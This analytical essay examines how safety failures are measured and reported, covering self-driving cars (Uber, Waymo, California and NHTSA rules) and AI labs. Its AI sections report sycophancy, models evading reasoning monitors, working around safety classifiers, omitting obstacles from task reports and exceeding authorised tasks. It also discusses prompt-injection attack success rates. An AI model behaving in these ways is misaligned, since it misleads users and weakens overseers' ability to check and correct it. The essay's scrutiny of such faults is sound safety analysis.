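The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit was poorly equipped to do this. The unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It filmed its operators but seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, checks of these videos caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. The company kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could tell what share of checks found one. Uber relied on operators watching the road to compensate for the braking delay, but it had no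 figure for how often they were watching.

### California's disengagement reports

California required companies to report problems that had not led to a crash. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, they filed annual reports of disengagements, occasions when the autonomous mode was switched off because the technology had failed or safe operation required it. Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives what looks like a reliability score.

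The Tempe trip shows how misleading a score based on disengagements could be. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging. She took over and switched it back on ten seconds later. She disengaged it again when she grabbed the wheel just before the impact. A count would treat these two events as equal. An operator watching television will miss some errors that an attentive one would correct, and so will record fewer disengagements. A cautious operator who takes over whenever in doubt will record more, which makes the same car look worse.

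The *Final Statement of Reasons* for new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives the overreporting of routine deactivations as a reason for dropping disengagement reports. The reports covered test driving, which came to more than 9 million miles in the last full reporting year, to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*. They also had a large gap, because companies did not have to report disengagements by vehicles running under deployment permits, which cover operation after the testing stage.

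California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies now report system failures instead, meaning malfunctions or degradations that prevent the system from driving reliably. In tests with a driver, a failure counts only if the driver takes over in response to it. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes a late draft that required these reports monthly for driverless tests and quarterly for deployed vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see an automated car break a traffic law can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech.

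The new reports should contain less noise, but they leave more to the companies' judgement. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car has misread a scene, although all its parts are working. If the company decides that the driver braked as a precaution and not in response to a malfunction, it no longer has to count the event, as it did under the old rule. A police notice can record the problem only if the car goes on to break the law and an officer sees it.

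### The federal order and its $1,000 threshold

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles under an order it first issued in 2021. It amended the order for the third time in April 2025, and the changes took effect on 16 June. NHTSA now requires reports of the most severe crashes within five days and of less severe ones monthly.

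Companies now have to report a less severe crash only if it meets one of three conditions: the property damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or the automated car struck something. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, says companies can now leave out, for example, a crash in which another vehicle hits an automated car and does less than $1,000 of damage, nobody goes to hospital, and neither vehicle needs a tow.

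NHTSA presents the changes as streamlining. A bumper scraped by another driver in slow traffic may reveal little about the automated car. The agency also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. NHTSA warns that duplicate reports can push the totals in some charts above the true number of crashes.

Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomes the decision to keep the order, which advisers to the incoming president had reportedly wanted to abolish. But the group objects to the exemptions and says the new version does not meaningfully address underreporting. In 33 of the 37 cases on Uber's list, another vehicle had hit the test car, and today a company could omit any of those with only light damage. If a software update made a fleet brake needlessly, a cluster of minor rear-end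 collisions might be the first sign.

Companies also no longer have to file a report for a month without crashes. This saves paperwork, but NHTSA can no longer tell from the reports alone whether a company that filed nothing had no crashes or failed to report them. The new criteria also make figures from before and after the change hard to compare, as with the stapler reports.

### Waymo and the school buses

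A car that breaks the law without hitting anything does not appear in the federal crash reports. On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a robotaxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove past a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Traffic must stop for these signals so that children can cross. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week.

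The school district in Austin, Texas, soon reported 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the Austin district's lawyer wrote that five of the 19 happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district about its software updates.

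The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would do so, and also asked about a software fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports the company's view that an update on 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

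In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Every affected car had already received the update meant to fix the defect by the time Waymo filed the report.

The violations continued. By late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 with video cameras on its buses, according to Education Week (2026). NTSB opened its own investigation, which includes incidents on 12 and 14 January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

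The update did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. Waymo's cars may have met more buses after the update. Austin's figures show 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and four more in the next two, which suggests some improvement, although those two months included the winter holidays. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's total is hidden from the public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. But not every violation leads to a citation, and schools were closed for the summer during part of that period. To measure the effect of the fix, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they illegally passed.

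### Safer on average, with the same error

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* quotes another company figure, a fivefold reduction in all injury crashes. Both figures can be correct even if the cars keep passing school buses.

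Suppose human drivers would injure 120 pedestrians over a distance in which robotaxis injure ten. Over that distance, the robotaxis meet 10,000 stopped school buses and illegally pass 100 of them. If one illegal pass in 100 injures a child, this error accounts for one of the ten injuries. If a software update then doubles the illegal passes to 200, the expected number of injuries rises from ten to 11, and the robotaxis are still almost 11 times safer than human drivers. If by luck the extra passes injure no one, the injury rate doesn't change.

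In this example, replacing the robotaxis with human drivers would injure about 110 more people. That is a strong argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, but a weaker one against the Austin district's request, which would have removed them only at the times when most children were boarding or leaving buses. Because the cars run the same software, an update can correct an error throughout the fleet, but the error can remain in thousands of cars if the update is poor.

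### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, can be used to count an illegal pass as a failure even when nobody is hurt. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the writing of the standard, explains in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers need not address every item in it, since the aim is to keep them from missing one that matters.

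The standard also uses safety performance indicators (SPIs), which Koopman defines in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Each SPI is tied to a particular claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold, giving a result of true or false. A true result supports the claim, and a false result falsifies it even if there has been no crash.

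A robotaxi company might claim, for example, that its cars stay stopped until a school bus switches off its lights. The SPI could require fewer than one illegal pass for every 100,000 stopped buses. In the example above, the cars passed 100 of 10,000, a thousand times the permitted rate. The cars would still injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers, but that would not make the claim about school buses true. The company would have to correct the software, keep the cars away from school buses, or change its safety case and justify the change.

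An SPI could also have exposed Uber's reliance on its operators. Uber delayed braking on the assumption that an operator would be watching the road and could take over within a second. It could have checked a random sample of operator videos and set a minimum share in which the operator had to be paying attention. Phone use would then have counted as evidence against the safety case for the braking delay, not only as a disciplinary matter.

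SPIs also have weaknesses. Developers choose the claims and thresholds, so a company can loosen an SPI that it keeps breaching, much as a software team can lower its uptime target. Someone also has to detect the breaches. If a car misreads a bus's signals, its own log may show a lawful manoeuvre. The Austin district found the violations with cameras on the buses, and an SPI that relied only on what the cars perceived might have shown no breach.

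## Released AI models: known faults and degraded service

Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded violations that did not appear in Waymo's injury figures. Users of AI models have likewise noticed faults that the developers' tests missed. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each published an inquiry into one such fault. Both companies also sell AI agents, models that act on a user's behalf, knowing that text an agent reads can sometimes take control of it.

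### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it ran in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, which means it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review. The release was complete on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault that lasted a few days could reach many of them.

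OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them on several reward signals, and adjusting the model towards answers that score well. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

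The combined update generally did well on sets of test questions, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some experienced staff who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good results from the test questions and the user trial more weight than the testers' unease, and launched the update.

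The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job without another lined up, and the model calls the plan brave. If the user clicks thumbs-up, the answer counts as a success. Similar ratings had helped to train the update, so good ratings in the trial partly confirmed that the training had worked, even if the advice was bad. Flattery could therefore improve the update's score, whereas NASA's inspectors at least recorded a scorched seal as damage.

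OpenAI later described the launch as "the wrong call", but overruling the testers was easier to defend at the time. Some testers were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, and a company that cancelled every update its staff found odd would release very few. To judge how much weight such objections deserve, OpenAI would need a record of all of them, including those raised before updates that turned out well. The engineers who plotted damage to the *Challenger* seals needed data from the undamaged flights for the same reason.

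OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination (stating invented facts), deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial figures looked good. Its tests for hallucination and deception had previously served mostly to track progress. The company also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to publish known limitations with smaller updates.

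By September 2026 OpenAI had a blocking test for its own staff's use of some models. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before any internal use of Astra and similar models. Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, so flattery is unlikely to be the main concern. A blocking test also needs a threshold for failure. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, noting that "absolute rates remain low".

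### Three bugs in Claude

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but Anthropic took weeks to find out why some of Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models. On 5 August 2025 the first bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4, a Claude model, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

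By then Anthropic's engineers had introduced two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other arose from a fault they already knew about. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among probable next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In December 2024 the engineers had found that their software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they had added a workaround. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. But it had also been hiding a deeper fault in another piece of software, and that fault now began to affect users.

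Anthropic's figures look very different depending on whether one counts requests or users. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, its tool for programmers, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even the early rate of 0.8% of requests could have affected that many users. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 requests would have a 1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 33% chance of at least one error. In practice, follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the wrong server too, so the errors were concentrated on fewer users, who had much worse service than the average rate suggests.

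The bugs also affected services unequally. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Customers on different services could therefore disagree about whether anything was wrong.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases changes to a small group first. These checks missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A programming test that records only whether the finished code works does not count an error that the model makes and then corrects, but a user waiting for the correction may notice it.

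Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. If users marked 2% of correctly routed answers and half of misrouted ones as bad, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the share of bad marks only to about 2.4%, which could look like normal variation. Misrouting 16% would raise it to nearly 10%.

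Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The bugs produced different symptoms on different services, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Those rules protect users, so the company could not simply drop them to find bugs faster. An error budget that counted only unanswered requests would not have helped, because misrouted requests still returned an answer.

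Anthropic deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began. On 12 September it announced on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes, and it closed the incident on 17 September. It has since developed tests that better distinguish working from broken versions of its systems. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers and build tools to investigate complaints without weakening privacy. These changes address the main gap, because the load change of 29 August happened after the model's release and a test before launch could not have caught it.

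In the post-mortem, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In June 2026, it disclosed that it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests for help with developing advanced language models, and that users would not see when the limit applied. Simon Willison (2026), an independent AI researcher, quotes the disclosure from the 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The limit depended on the content of a request, so it did not contradict the earlier statement. But it made complaints harder to interpret, because a user with a poor answer could not tell a deliberate limit from a bug. After an outcry, Anthropic told Wired that it would make the limits visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026).

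### Prompt injection as an accepted risk

OpenAI and Anthropic fixed the faults they described in 2025, but neither company expects a complete fix for prompt injection, in which a model treats text it reads as an instruction. For example, an agent that handles a user's email may mistake a sentence in a stranger's message for an order from the user. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, lists prompt injection among the key ways to attack agents. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month.

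*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that Willison (2025) quotes at length, applies Diane Vaughan's term to companies that sell agents. Rehberger thinks these companies have grown used to a danger they should not accept. Models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has written some of what they read, yet companies let model output trigger actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies relax their guard or drop human approval because "it worked last time". His main criticism is that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

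Willison had also worried that people might not care about prompt injection until it caused a loss large enough to make headlines. Some evidence of harm has since appeared. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. It also describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant that could expose data without the user doing anything. However, an average cost does not show how often such breaches occur, and researchers can find a vulnerability before any criminal uses it.

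AI companies treat prompt injection as a residual risk that they reduce, limit and disclose. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to 1% in tests against an adversary who combined several known techniques and adapted them. The company still considered this a "meaningful risk". It uses classifiers (programs that look for attacks) and expert testers, and enters outside competitions. Microsoft separates untrusted text from instructions and adds tools to detect attacks and limit their effects.

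This position resembles HSE's account of a tolerable risk. An agent that could not read email or web pages would be safe from hostile text in them but useless for much of the work people want. A company that publishes its failure rate also keeps the failure on record, unlike Marshall, which left the seals' launch constraint out of its readiness briefings.

The disagreement depends partly on which standard agents are held to, since Vaughan's term, normalization of deviance, describes departures from a standard. Software engineers have long tried to stop programs from carrying out commands hidden in data from untrusted sources. By that standard, an agent is defective if it can ever mistake text on a web page for its user's instructions. The companies instead judge an agent by whether attacks succeed rarely enough for its benefits to justify the risk. If they choose that standard openly, they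 are practicing risk acceptance. It becomes normalization if they gradually give agents more freedom without checking whether their original reasons for accepting the risk still hold.

### Success rates and exposure

OpenAI tests direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-ranking instructions, and indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text arrives through a tool such as a browser or an email account. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Cross reports that 0.01% of direct attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded in October. Indirect attacks succeed far more often, and agents are more exposed to them. Anthropic publishes success rates with and without the safeguards it places around a model. VentureBeat compares these rates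 for Opus 4.8, and the blog Superalign compares them for Opus 4.6.

| Model and date | Test of indirect injection | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer, safeguards off, 1 attempt | 17.8% | Superalign |
| | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6% | Superalign |
| | Safeguards on, 200 attempts | 57.1% | Superalign |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser, safeguards off, per attempt | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
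| | Browser, safeguards on, per attempt | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect tests, average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% | Cross |

A rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

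probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting through at least once in 10 attempts, about 63% in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and more than 99% in 500. A 1% success rate may therefore be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, as Gray Swan's measurements of an older model show. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. Ten attempts raised the figure to 33.6%, and 100 attempts to 63%. The formula would have predicted 38% and 99%. A likely explanation is that the model resists almost every attempt in some situations and gives way quickly in others, so repeating an attack helps only in the weak spots. (The 63% here matches the earlier example by coincidence,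 since the rate per attempt is almost five times higher.)

The expected number of successful attacks across a company's customers is the success rate multiplied by the number of attacks, whether or not the attacks are independent. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, a million attacks like those in the test would succeed about 28,700 times. If the next model halved the rate but wider use of agents tripled the number of attacks, successful attacks would rise by half, even though the system card would show an improvement.

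TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Most text that an agent reads is harmless, and a successful injection may achieve nothing if the agent can't access anything valuable. To estimate the harm, a company would need to know how many attacks its agents encountered and what the successful ones could access.

The rates are also hard to compare. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding task, with or without safeguards, but it failed often when it operated a computer through the screen. VentureBeat notes that the tests in OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only connectors, which link a model to other services, and used attacks the company already knew. Anthropic's 31.5% looks much worse, but it came from a different product. A company that tests more widely and publishes results measured without safeguards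 may appear less safe than one that does neither.

A company can also use the 31.5% to estimate the risk from safeguard outages. The safeguards around Opus 4.8 cut successful attacks by a factor of 63, so an hour with them off would carry as much risk as 63 hours with them on, assuming the same rate of attacks. If the company logged these outages, as nuclear plants must for some safety equipment, it would know how much of the year's risk came from them.

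A result of zero needs careful reading too. If the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 were a random sample of what agents encounter, a model that fails in 2.3% of scenarios would still pass all 129 one time in 20. Attackers also look for scenarios the testers did not think of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm found no successful attacks on Claude Code's Auto Mode in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but that Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample of attempts. Heaton thinks the zero supported a much narrower claim than a customer might assume, but does not think it was dishonest.

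Adding more attacks to a test may not help if they are all alike. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) warns that a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, may report thousands of findings that are one attack repeated. It describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A count of distinct weaknesses would be more informative than a count of attacks, though someone would have to decide which attacks exploit the same weakness, just as Google's engineers must decide which outages share a cause.

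The figures favor the companies and count against part of Rehberger's argument. NASA accepted deeper erosion as flights continued, whereas newer models have become harder to hijack. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

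He has a stronger case on human oversight. Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic check, and Anthropic made it the default in mid-August 2026. That may be a reasonable trade, since people who see dozens of such requests a day tend to approve them without reading them. But it removes a safeguard while use is growing, and the published success rates are not enough to tell whether the better models make up for this.

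Companies also ask users to watch for attacks. VentureBeat reports that Willison, after trying Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, objected that it was not "fair to tell regular non-programmer users to watch out" for signs of prompt injection. Few such users will have read the attack success rates in a system card. They are also unlikely to report a successful attack, because they may not notice it if the agent follows an attacker's instructions and still delivers the summary they asked for.

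## Risk thresholds in AI labs' safety frameworks

AI labs can measure how often prompt injection succeeds in a test, but they have no such rate for a disaster that has never happened, such as an attacker using a model to develop a new biological weapon. For such dangers, they set risk thresholds in advance and publish them in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for their most capable models.

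### From a test result to an accepted risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that could sabotage organisations that rely on them, and one concerns models that could automate research. A model crosses the higher weapons threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to develop a novel weapon that might do as much damage as COVID-19.

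Anthropic does not fix in advance how it will test whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its staff weigh results from automated tests and exercises with human experts. If they conclude that a model has crossed it, Anthropic plans to extend the safeguards it already uses against known weapons to more kinds of request. These safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and security controls against theft of the model.

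Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether to accept the residual risk. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. They need both bodies' approval only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering the residual risk, the reasons for accepting it, and notable changes or lapses in the safeguards since the last report.

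OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same basic parts:

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
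| Thresholds | Four written descriptions of capabilities | "High" and "Critical" in each area | "Critical capability levels", with alert thresholds set below them |
| Who accepts the residual risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A company governance body |
| Main public record | Risk Reports and system cards | System cards | Model cards and framework reports |

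### Just below the line

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher weapons threshold.

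*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the evidence from the system card. Teams used the model on research problems involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

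Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold, but he wants to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The estimate of working days saved had risen by almost 80% from one model to the next. If it rises by the same percentage again, to about 27 days, Anthropic's staff will still have to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and outsiders will have no figure to check that judgment against.

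He also doubts that the method would catch a step change in advance, because someone may find a way around the weaknesses that now limit the models. The system card gives this worry some support, as the teams had significant operational problems that may have come partly from Anthropic's products rather than the model. A better product could therefore raise the scores without a new model, and there would be no new round of tests unless Anthropic chose to run one.

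A threshold also turns a graded result into a yes or a no. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 placed that model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and the company released the public version with the same biology safeguards as its predecessor. In a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as "inconclusive" because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but until someone builds a better one, an inconclusive result has much the same practical effect as a pass.

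Nuclear regulators avoid some of this loss by defining several bands of risk below the most serious one, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose. Anthropic took a comparable step in February 2026 by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its policy required such an analysis only for models above the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model could not do this, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

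### One model shelved, another released with known faults

Capability thresholds concern what a model could do, whereas OpenAI's decisions about two models in autumn 2026 concerned how the models behaved. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks they had authorised.

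OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

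This fault matters because it hides other failures. Suppose an accountant asks an agent to add up 12 monthly files and one of them is missing. If the agent mentions the gap, the accountant can look for the file. If it adds up 11 files and presents the total as complete, neither the accountant nor anyone counting complaints will know that it failed.

The two decisions may be consistent. An agent that exceeds its authority can do damage its user never approved, and OpenAI had a partial remedy for the omissions, at least in Codex. To check whether the decisions are consistent, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests and the score at which OpenAI blocks a release. Labs publish system cards with the models they release, so the public record can omit a shelved model. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the last Astra model it had released, not with the model it had rejected.

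GPT-6.2's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in a separate review, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A steady score is weaker evidence of steady behaviour if the model has become better at recognising a test.

### What a reader can follow from card to card

System cards let readers track some faults from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and gives undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. Anthropic had no commercial reason to advertise the last two findings, but a customer who relies on the model to refuse such requests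 can act on them.

The comparisons are harder to combine into a trend. Anthropic describes the model's overall misaligned behaviour as a slight regression from Opus 5 but an improvement on Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, so whether the model got better or worse depends on which earlier model it is compared with. Comparing each model only with recent ones can also hide slow change. If each release showed a fault 10% more often than the one before, a lab could truthfully report a slight regression in every model's card, and the fault would be almost twice as common after seven releases.

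Here too, rates are hard to interpret without the totals they are based on. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with such checks switched off. It reports that these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response by the model). To tell whether such cases are becoming more common, a reader needs the number of completions for each model and some assurance that the monitors have not changed in the meantime.

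### Thresholds that moved

Labs have loosened their frameworks several times, in some cases as their models approached a threshold. Anthropic's policy ends with a list of every revision since 2023 and, for most of them, the reason. Some revisions strengthened the policy. In October 2024 the company added a threshold for automated AI research, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. The changes below relaxed a requirement or narrowed what counts as crossing a threshold. ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had defined in detail at the time.

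| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and act autonomously prompts more testing, and no longer triggers ASL-3 automatically | At the levels first considered, these abilities "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard" |
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
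| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affect the risk |
| February 2026 | No promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what other companies do | A "collective action problem" |
| May 2026 | New definition of the higher weapons threshold | "to better track the threat model of concern" |
| July 2026 | AI's contribution to research does not count by itself if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" |

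Several of these reasons are persuasive. Before doubling the interval, Anthropic had completed one set of tests three days late, and it thought the delay had improved the results. But as with an enlarged error budget, a delay that breached the old rule is allowed under the new one.

The timing of the May 2025 change invites suspicion because Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the weapons threats behind ASL-3 involve many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the argument a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

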